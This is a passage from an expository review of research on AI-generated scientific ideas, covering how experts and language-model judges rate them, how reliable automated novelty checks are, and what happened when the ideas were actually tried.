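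All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style so that the wording wouldn't reveal their origin. 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, and the difference was larger than chance could easily explain. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure of that.

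The comparison wasn't quite even, because each person submitted one idea written on request, while the system submitted the best of about 200. The result covers only how the ideas looked on paper, so Si and colleagues then had researchers carry them out.

Ideas that look new may still not interest the people who would have to work on them. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked 110 group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, to rate collaborations that OpenAI's GPT-4 had proposed for them based on their recent papers. The 4,451 ideas averaged 2.40 on a scale from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The group leaders gave 37% of the ideas the lowest rating and 25% a 4 or a 5.

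Doctoral students did about as well as the AI models in a small comparison. Seven students wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, who didn't know where any idea came from. The leaders gave a 4 or a 5 to 29% of the students' ideas, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of those from the newer GPT-5.2. Chance could account for these differences. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the comparison shows little about what people can do with more time.

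Gu and Krenn generated some of the ideas by giving GPT-4 pairs of concepts that a separate program predicted would attract many citations if combined. These ideas averaged 2.35, slightly below the 2.45 for ideas built on random pairs. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the ideas experts find interesting are the ones that would be highly cited.

The group leaders preferred collaborations with people whose work was close to their own. A much larger survey, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found the same preference. The researchers contacted scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints, papers posted online before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model had extracted the problem each paper addressed, without the paper's own hypotheses, and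 26 models had then proposed hypotheses for it. Each scientist was asked to rate five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Scientists were more willing to adopt a hypothesis the more closely it resembled their own. They considered such hypotheses less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Some of this may be vanity, but resemblance to a published hypothesis was also a good reason to think a new one was true, because they had already tested their own hypotheses and scientists mostly publish the ones that hold up.

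The scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on its probability as on its novelty or its feasibility. Readers with these priorities would tend to prefer the plausible idea A from the earlier example to idea B, the long shot with the higher expected value. Bao and colleagues didn't ask how much each hypothesis would matter if it were true, so their ratings leave out one of the three numbers needed to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

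Highly cited scientists were less willing than their colleagues to adopt AI-generated hypotheses, although they didn't rate the quality of those hypotheses any lower.

### Rating the same idea twice

A rating is of little use if the same person would give a very different one a month later. To test this, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. A language model wrote six of the ideas in each round. The seventh came from a recent paper in the researcher's field and was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know they would see it again.

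The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, so this is not clear evidence that standards drifted in one direction, despite the paper's title. There is stronger evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent. Their two ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice, and the typical error in one rating was about 1.6 points. A researcher's rating would have to change by 4.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.585) before we could be confident that the researcher had changed their mind, so a change from 4 to 7 might just be rating error.

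Such inconsistency makes it hard to tell whether an AI system has improved. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI judge to match the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which would have looked like progress without the repeated idea. But that idea had gained 0.44 points without changing, and once Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's shift, the new ideas' gain disappeared. Their data can't rule out a real improvement, since the interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45.

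Different readers disagree as well, even about finished papers. Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that when one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they corrected for generally harsh or generous reviewers and estimated that about half of the variation in scores reflected a quality that reviewers agreed on, and the other half individual opinion.

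Averaging several reviewers' scores should cancel out much of that individual opinion. If half of the variation is shared, the averages of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at 0.75, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/3). The two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influence one another, which makes an opinion peculiar to the committee look like a quality of the paper.

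### Getting experts to agree

Experts may hardly agree when they have only a proposal to judge. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran into this problem in *TASTE*, when they built a test of whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They had no outcomes to use as right answers, so they looked for judgements that experienced researchers share.

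Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, read each proposal and inferred which questions might have led to it. The team discarded the unsuitable questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. The model then wrote new proposals to answer these questions, and the team kept three per question, 135 in total.

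Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, four for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and described their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal. Each group of four then split into pairs, and each pair had about four minutes per proposal to discuss disagreements before both members revised their scores.

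Two people who have just discussed something tend to agree about it, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the two members of the other pair. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals written for the same question, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
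|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Before the discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing, and discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. This group had 65 comparisons, less than a fifth of the total, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The 68% is also the highest rate among six groups, so luck probably raised it a little.

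To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Few pairs for the same question met this standard, so they added pairs for different questions. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals, so they compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs of proposals where someone in another discussion pair had scored both.

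They also recorded the discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct such mistakes in a short conversation. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. If Kuhn was right that such weights are a matter of judgement, more discussion may not resolve disagreements about them.

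### What agreement can hide

Keeping only the judgements experts share makes a test more reliable but also easier. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of proposals, and the better proposal is obvious in 20 pairs but they can only guess in the other 80. Two experts will agree on about 60 pairs, the 20 obvious ones and half of the rest. A test made from the 20 obvious pairs would have 100% agreement, and an AI judge could get full marks on it even if it could only guess on the other 80.

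The selection in TASTE is less extreme, but it leaves out most of the choices the researchers were unsure about, which are the ones a funder most needs help with. It may also leave out some of the best ideas. Readers will probably disagree about a long shot like idea B, because some will focus on the small chance of success and others on the large benefit, so it is less likely to appear in a test that depends on agreement.

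Agreement isn't a measure of correctness either, although the two are related if readers make their mistakes independently. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each of two readers picks it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two readers each independently have an 80% chance of picking the better of two proposals, they agree 68% of the time. If each has a 62% chance, they agree only 53% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the majority of 25 such readers would pick the better proposal about 89% of the time. An agreement rate of 53% therefore doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though the rate in TASTE is also compatible with pure guessing.

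The formula no longer holds if readers share a mistaken belief. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a committee is going to make mistakes anyway, inconsistent ones may be better, because consistent mistakes could shut out one type of paper. The ten researchers in TASTE all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they probably shared some assumptions that no comparison among them could expose.

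### AI judges

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 language models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs, and the worst in about 41%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing and the ranking of the other models means little.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have been right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The models' explanations suggest that they often favoured the proposal that answered the question better, although they were told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The task's setup may therefore explain some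 of the gap between models and researchers.

The researchers also had an advantage, because their estimated 77% comes from scores they had revised after talking to a colleague, whereas each model judged alone. More time to reason helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but most of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way did not improve consistently.

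AI judges also did badly in Bao and colleagues' survey. Three language models rated the hypotheses on the scientists' scale, and none of their ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35. The models rated nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference. The model with the highest correlation, which could search the web, agreed with a scientist on which hypothesis was more probable 55% of the time, and on which was more novel only 43% of the time.

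Training on the scientists' ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues used them to build a reward model, which in biology predicted the scientist's preference correctly 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. They note that these figures exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, though those reviewers were comparing finished papers. How often two scientists would agree about the survey's hypotheses is unknown, because each set went to only one scientist. The reward model may also have learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas along with their knowledge of what makes a good hypothesis. A system trained to score well on it could then produce safe suggestions that resemble existing work.

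In two other studies, AI judges did fairly well without such training. Before Si and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank ideas, they tested it on pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, one accepted and one rejected. It picked the accepted one 71% of the time. The model may have seen some of these papers in its training data. The submissions also described finished experiments, so the proposals could include details that the researchers had settled on only after seeing what worked.

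Gu and Krenn had the language model GPT-4o compare ideas in pairs and ranked them by the results. An idea that a group leader had rated 4 or 5 ranked above a lower-rated one 67% of the time. About 46% of the top five ideas had received a 4 or 5, compared with 24% of all the ideas ranked. However, GPT-4o had seen the titles of the group leaders' recent papers. The group leaders preferred ideas close to their own work, so GPT-4o could have done this well partly by matching ideas to the topics of those papers.

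### Scores and later citations

These comparisons don't show whether the ideas that readers prefer turn out better. Researchers can test this with conference papers, because conferences keep the review scores and the papers gather citations. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 NeurIPS submissions about seven years later and compared each paper's average score with the logarithm of its citations, which keeps a few famous papers from dominating the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051 (standard error 0.049), which is indistinguishable from zero.

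Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared in other conferences or journals. Among these papers, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Some of this pattern would appear even if reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well, because of an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. Suppose scores and the logarithm of citations correlate at 0.3 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the quarter with the highest scores. The accepted papers' scores then have only about half the spread of scores across all submissions, but their citations vary almost as much, for reasons unrelated to the scores. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the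 correlation falls to about 0.15 among the accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected ones.

The calculation reproduces the 0.22 that Cortes and Lawrence found among the rejected papers. The 0.051 among the accepted papers is lower than the predicted 0.15, but only by about two standard errors, and the 0.22 is uncertain too. So the reviewers may have been no worse at judging strong papers than weak ones. Their skill may have been harder to detect among papers with similar scores.

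Studying all the submissions together wouldn't fully solve the problem, because acceptance brings a paper readers and therefore citations, whatever its quality.

Even if range restriction explains the whole pattern, the reviewers' scores predicted citations only modestly well. A correlation of 0.3 means the scores account for 9% of the variation in the logarithm of citations. Inconsistent scoring is not enough to explain this, because the two committees' averages correlated at 0.55, so their scores could in principle have correlated with a later outcome at up to about 0.74 (√0.55). Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and reviewers who cared about rigour were not trying to predict them. But the reviewers were reading finished papers with results. People who rate an untested idea have less information, so their scores are probably less predictive.

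The wording of the question also matters. NeurIPS had asked reviewers separately whether a paper could have a major impact, and among accepted papers the answers correlated with later citations at 0.16, more strongly than the overall scores did. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract more citations. If so, reviewer confidence may be a poor guide to AI-written proposals, because a language model can describe a bad idea as clearly as a good one.

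## Whether an idea is new

The reviewers who compared human and AI ideas for Si and colleagues rated the AI ideas as more novel, but a high rating doesn't show that an idea is unpublished. A literature search can partly check this before anyone tries the idea.

### Three meanings of "new"

People use "new" to describe an idea that the person rating it has not seen before, one that is absent from the literature, or one that is unlike anything the field would have produced anyway.

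Suppose a 2023 workshop paper described the five-language method for catching false statements and called it "cross-lingual voting". A reviewer who had never seen that paper would call the proposal new, although it is already in the literature. Now suppose no such paper exists, but three laboratories are running the experiment and will publish within months. Even a perfect search would find nothing, but the field would soon have the method even without the proposal. Conversely, a chemist who revives a method from a forgotten 1958 paper is proposing something old that nobody else was going to try.

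An idea's later value depends most on whether the field would have produced it anyway. In the earlier example it would have, because another group was three years behind with the five-language method.

Researchers can't compare today's ideas with future papers, but they can compare ideas generated from older literature with the papers that followed. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The test counts a match as a success because it suggests that the model chooses problems as researchers do, but a match also means that the field produced the idea without the model's help. A proposal without a match isn't necessarily a useful new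 idea, since bad ideas also go unmatched.

### How an automated check works

Most automated novelty checks look for an idea in the literature. The Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the idea into search queries, made of keywords and titles that a similar paper might have.
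2. A search engine for research papers returns candidates. The program keeps those whose text is most similar to the idea, and a language model ranks them by whether they share its purpose, method, evaluation and field of application.
3. A language model compares the idea with the ten papers at the top of the ranking.
4. The model decides whether the idea is novel and gives its reasons.

The first step fails when an earlier paper describes the same method in other words. Si and colleagues published four of their system's proposals as examples, including one for estimating how confident a language model is in its answers. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found that this proposal's method matched, step by step, that of a 2023 paper, whose authors agreed. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly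 each pair of items is connected. A search for "resonance" would probably miss the paper. The proposal had passed the system's own novelty check and expert review.

Gupta and Pruthi also measured how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right paper. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether two language models could detect the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
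|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

If Claude recognises a copy equally often whenever it has the original, its searches must have found the right paper about 58% of the time (51.3/88.8). GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it wrote the disguised versions. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar detected none of a sample of 36 proposals. All of these proposals were copies, so the test doesn't show how often the tools would wrongly reject a new idea.

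Giving a model related papers can also make its judgment of novelty worse. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) examined ten cases in which a model's verdict changed from right to wrong after it received such papers. In one, the idea combined two concepts in a way that reviewers had considered original, but the model dismissed it as a combination of existing ingredients after reading one paper on each concept. In another, the model had correctly called an idea a broad mixture of known parts, then called it novel because none of the papers it received contained the whole mixture.

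The final decision depends on what counts as novel. Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, method or evaluation, or if it applies a known method in a new field. By that definition, using the five-language method on questions about tax law would be novel as long as nobody had done it. An older checker in The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, treats an idea as novel if its search ends without a verdict. Shahid and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which the checker classed micro-batching, a well-established technique for training neural networks, as novel.

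### Looking for the original

Reviewers scoring an idea for novelty may miss a source they would find if they suspected copying. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 specialists in language processing to assume that AI-written research was copied and to look for the originals. The specialists examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals and 4 published examples from Si and colleagues' system, and 10 papers by The AI Scientist.

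The specialists scored each document from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the document was completely original, a 4 that much of its method came from two or three earlier papers without credit, and a 5 that its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point. Whenever a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors.

The source authors' replies confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if it includes the cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. The specialists gave only two documents a 1. With so few documents, the confirmed share could plausibly be from 14% to 37% in a larger sample of the same kind. The specialists had limited time to search, so they probably missed some sources. But people told to look for copying may see it where there is none, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score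 by two points or more.

The study had no human-written proposals for comparison. A suspicious reader might trace some human proposals to earlier papers too, so the 24% isn't evidence that language models copy more often than people do. The study does show that a high novelty rating from experts is weak evidence that an idea is absent from the literature. Two of the four examples from Si and colleagues were among the 12 confirmed cases.

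### How reliably models judge novelty

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether language models can tell more novel ideas from less novel ones. Sternlicht and colleagues based the correct answers on peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. A language model picked out the sentences in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student who checked 50 of these sentences agreed with the model on 47.

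Sternlicht and colleagues counted a paper as novel if it was accepted, its rating was in the top tenth of its research area, most of its reviewers praised its originality, and none disputed it. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This gave 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The researchers then removed the experimental results from the papers' abstracts so that each would read like an untested idea.

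For a second test, the researchers paired each novel paper with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt, given only the research area. They assumed that the AI idea was always less novel. As a check, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs without being told which idea was which, and picked the human idea as more novel every time. The study's best AI judge had got 25 of those pairs wrong.

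Six language models then judged which idea in each pair was more novel. When both ideas came from people, the models were right 80% to 87% of the time, counting a tie as half right. When one came from a model, they were right 57% to 88% of the time. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the two ideas in each human pair came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. The novel papers were also better rated overall, so a judge could have scored well by recognising strong papers without considering novelty.

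The wording of the question made a large difference to accuracy. The table shows the results for two of the models, again counting ties as half right.

| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.4, both ideas human | GPT-5.4, one idea AI-written | Claude Opus 4.6, one idea AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more novel idea, using a detailed definition | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not; find the novel one | 85% | 95% | 100% |
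| Find the idea that is novel | 78% | 46% | 86% |

Leaving out the information about reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs that included an AI-written idea. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so these changes reveal errors even without assuming that the human idea is always more novel. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge told that conference reviewers praised one of the ideas may simply choose the one that resembles a real paper. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format to reduce differences in style, but the wording still mattered, and the content may also have revealed which ideas came from human papers.

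A common error was to give too much credit for combining existing methods. The detailed instructions warned against this. Removing the warnings made all six models less accurate on pairs with an AI-written idea, but made little difference on pairs of human-written ideas.

More computing didn't solve the problem of judging whether an idea is new. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web without limit, did no better than several older models that were each given five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. The Idea Novelty Checker and The AI Scientist's checker both scored lower than the cheapest plain prompt to a language model.

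This unreliability matters most when developers use such a judge to claim that a new system has more novel ideas than an old one. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of stronger and weaker models, changing the instructions altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The share of pairs that the stronger model won moved by as much as 29 percentage points.

AI judges may also respond to claims of novelty in the text. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles submitted to a national assessment of British research. ChatGPT gave higher average scores to abstracts containing phrases that claim novelty. Those articles may have scored higher partly because they really were more novel, so the study doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores. If they did, a language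 model might be able to raise a proposal's score by adding such a phrase, whether or not the idea is new.

### Different ideas of the same kind

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared whole collections of ideas, because checking ideas one at a time can't show whether they resemble one another. They started with 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier works that each paper had probably built on. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Another model classified every human and AI idea by its reason for doing the research and its type of method, with seven categories for each.

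Only 12% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. People more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had confused.

To measure how evenly the ideas were spread over the seven categories, Chen and colleagues used *normalised entropy*:

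H = −Σ p log p / log 7

Here p is the share of ideas in each category. H is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if all the ideas fall into one. When the ideas were grouped by the reason behind the research, H was 0.93 for people's ideas and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models'.

The task may have exaggerated the difference. The models were given a handful of papers and told to look for gaps across them, which encourages proposals that connect the papers. The people had chosen their own reading, and their ideas had already survived testing and publication. But Chen and colleagues report that the models showed the same preference under other instructions, and that two of them still showed it when working from summaries of the full papers. Two models produced more concentrated ideas when allowed to reason for longer. Bao and colleagues, in their survey of scientists, found that reasoning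 models explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the task or on how variety is measured.

Such a collection can pass a novelty check because many combinations of known methods and known problems are unpublished. A model can combine 100 known methods with 100 known problems in 10,000 ways. If researchers have published 500 of these combinations, the other 9,500 are absent from the literature. A reader may find one of them fresh, but after seeing fifty will notice that they all apply a known method to a known problem. None of the 9,500 includes a method outside the original 100 or a challenge to the problem's importance.

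A narrow collection is also more likely to contain ideas that somebody else will have anyway. For the same paper's earlier works, two models' ideas resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. Two laboratories that ask different models for a proposal may therefore get much the same one. When Ai2 used its PreScience benchmark to simulate twelve months of AI research, the simulated papers were also less diverse, and less novel, than the ones researchers wrote, mainly because of the step in which a model generated each paper's contribution.

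### What a novelty check is good for

Even a perfect novelty check would not show how valuable an idea is. There are about 75 million ways to choose five languages from a list of a hundred, so the five-language proposal has about 75 million versions. Nearly all of them are absent from the literature, but hardly anyone would gain from more than one of them.

Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, treats novelty and usefulness as separate parts of creative work and argues that citations are a proxy only for usefulness. OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, is considering a novelty score based on the winning entry in an international competition. According to RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, the organisers judged entries by how well they matched expert ratings of nearly 38,000 publications. Such a score could make experts' opinions of novelty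 easier to obtain, but it would miss the same kinds of novelty that the experts miss.

There is still a good case for checking novelty first. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, warn that without reliable automated checks, people will waste effort and computing time on ideas others have already explored. Suppose a funder has 50 proposals that would each take two months to try, and 12 repeat published work, which is the share Gupta and Pruthi confirmed. A check that catches half of the 12 saves a year of work. If it also wrongly rejects four of the new ideas, the funder can ask the language model for four more.

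A novelty check works best if it must cite any earlier paper that contains the idea, so that a person can confirm the match. A verdict of "novel" may only mean that the search missed earlier work. The funder should also ask how the earlier attempt turned out, because an old idea that failed may since have become feasible.

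## What happens when the ideas are tried

Somebody has to carry out an idea to find out whether it works. Doing so shows the idea's *short-run success*, for example whether a new method beats existing ones or a drug kills cancer cells in a dish. Short-run success is still a proxy for later value, but it depends on an experiment's outcome and not only on what a reader expects.

### Forty-three trials

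In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas from their earlier rating study, 19 written by people and 24 by the system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning where it came from. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Then 58 specialists, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. Wages, bonuses and reviewers' fees came to about $120,000, which helps explain why such trials are rare.

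The table shows the average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after the trials.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

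Before the trials, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, by more than chance would easily explain. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, and their score on each measure had fallen significantly more than the human ideas' score.

It's less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones. If every review counts as separate evidence, the human ideas' final lead is significant on every measure except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project all cover the same experiment, and when each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant. Both groups scored poorly, with overall averages around 4 or lower on a scale where 6 meant just good enough for a major AI conference.

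The early ratings were little help in predicting which ideas would succeed. Overall scores before and after the trial correlated at −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could plausibly be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.32, so the ratings may have had modest predictive value that the study was too small to detect. Only one researcher tried each idea, so the final score also depended on that person's skill and luck.

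### Faults that only a trial reveals

Si and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reviewers seeing more after the trials than they could in the proposals. People reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One called an AI idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers who saw the results marked down one AI idea for barely improving on a simple instruction to be empathetic. They also noticed heavy computing use and missing comparisons with other methods, which earlier readers had almost entirely overlooked. The researcher who tried another AI idea had to drop part of the plan because the dataset it named didn't exist.

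Some of the AI ideas were also too ambitious for one researcher to carry out in full. Six included evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The use of native speakers had been a major reason for one idea's high excitement score. But leaving out all six ideas hardly changes the results, so these substitutions explain little of the fall.

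Careless execution doesn't seem to explain it either. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed the human and AI ideas about equally faithfully, and gave the code for both the same average score. The researchers did spend less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours against 113 on the human ones. Another 23 recruits never finished, almost all for personal reasons, according to Si and colleagues. If people were more likely to give up on weak ideas, the comparison could be slightly distorted.

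The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily when they had a full paper to read. Or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else about the idea, since changes in an idea's novelty score and its overall score correlated at 0.81.

### Luck in the selection

Anyone who picks the best-looking of many candidates should expect to be disappointed. An idea's rating reflects its quality but also luck, such as a generous reader, and the top-rated idea has probably had plenty of both. Suppose ratings and true quality both follow normal distributions, and we measure each in standard deviations above the average idea. If the two correlate at r, then

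expected quality = r × rating

At a correlation of 0.3, the higher-rated of two random ideas is the better one about 60% of the time. The table shows what to expect of the top-rated idea at that correlation.

| Number of ideas | Rating of the top-rated idea | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The winner among 1,000 ideas is rated 3.2 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality is only 1.0 above. On average, about 240 of the other 999 ideas are better, and there's a 15% chance that the winner is worse than the average idea. Generating more ideas mostly widens the gap between the winner's rating and its quality. Going from 10 ideas to 1,000 raises the winner's expected quality by half a standard deviation. A funder could get almost the same gain by keeping the 10 ideas and finding a judge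 whose ratings correlate with quality at 0.6.

Selection could produce the pattern Si and colleagues found. The AI ideas were the best of about 200 on each topic, whereas each person submitted only one, so we would expect the AI ideas' scores to fall further.

But luck alone can't account for it. Claude picked the AI ideas, one researcher made a second selection by hand, and other people gave the "before" scores. If Claude had overrated an idea by chance, these readers would have had no reason to overrate it too, so the idea would have lost that advantage before the trials began. The readers would also have scored some ideas too high and others too low by chance, but because Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, these errors should roughly cancel out over 24 ideas.

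Selection can still explain the fall if Claude and the readers make the same mistakes. Suppose both are too easily impressed by ambitious plans. Claude's favourites among 200 ideas would then include many overambitious ones, the readers would overrate them too, and only a trial would correct the error. The trials would have exposed real faults, but selection would have made those faults unusually common.

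The study can't show how much of the fall in scores came from selection, because Si and colleagues didn't try a random sample of the AI ideas that Claude rejected. If the selected ideas fell by two points and the random ones by only half a point, selection would explain most of the fall. A second group of readers could also rate the original proposals again, to show how much scores change when nobody runs an experiment.

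A funder would want to know which explanation is right. A better judge would help if Claude chose badly from a reasonable collection, but if most of the 200 ideas had similar faults, the funder would need a better source of ideas.

### Predicting the result

Accurate enough predictions would make many trials unnecessary. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two methods compared in the same conference paper did better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers had a model summarise each method without its results. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search older papers. It then picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included at least one method published after the model's training data ended. Without the extra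 training, it was right about half the time.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs from language processing to 25 specialists, five for each of five topics. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is very uncertain. The specialists' votes reflected little shared knowledge, since individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

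A stricter test used the ideas that Si and colleagues had tried, whose results were still unpublished. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with an existing method, and the system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If the existing method won 21 of the 33 pairs, always picking it would have given the same score.

The published pairs may be easier to judge than fresh proposals because, as with the rewritten conference submissions that Claude ranked, the descriptions may include details that the researchers settled on only after their experiments. Wen and colleagues checked for some simpler shortcuts and found that the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older method had won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't fool it. They acknowledge that it may still rely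 on misleading features they didn't test.

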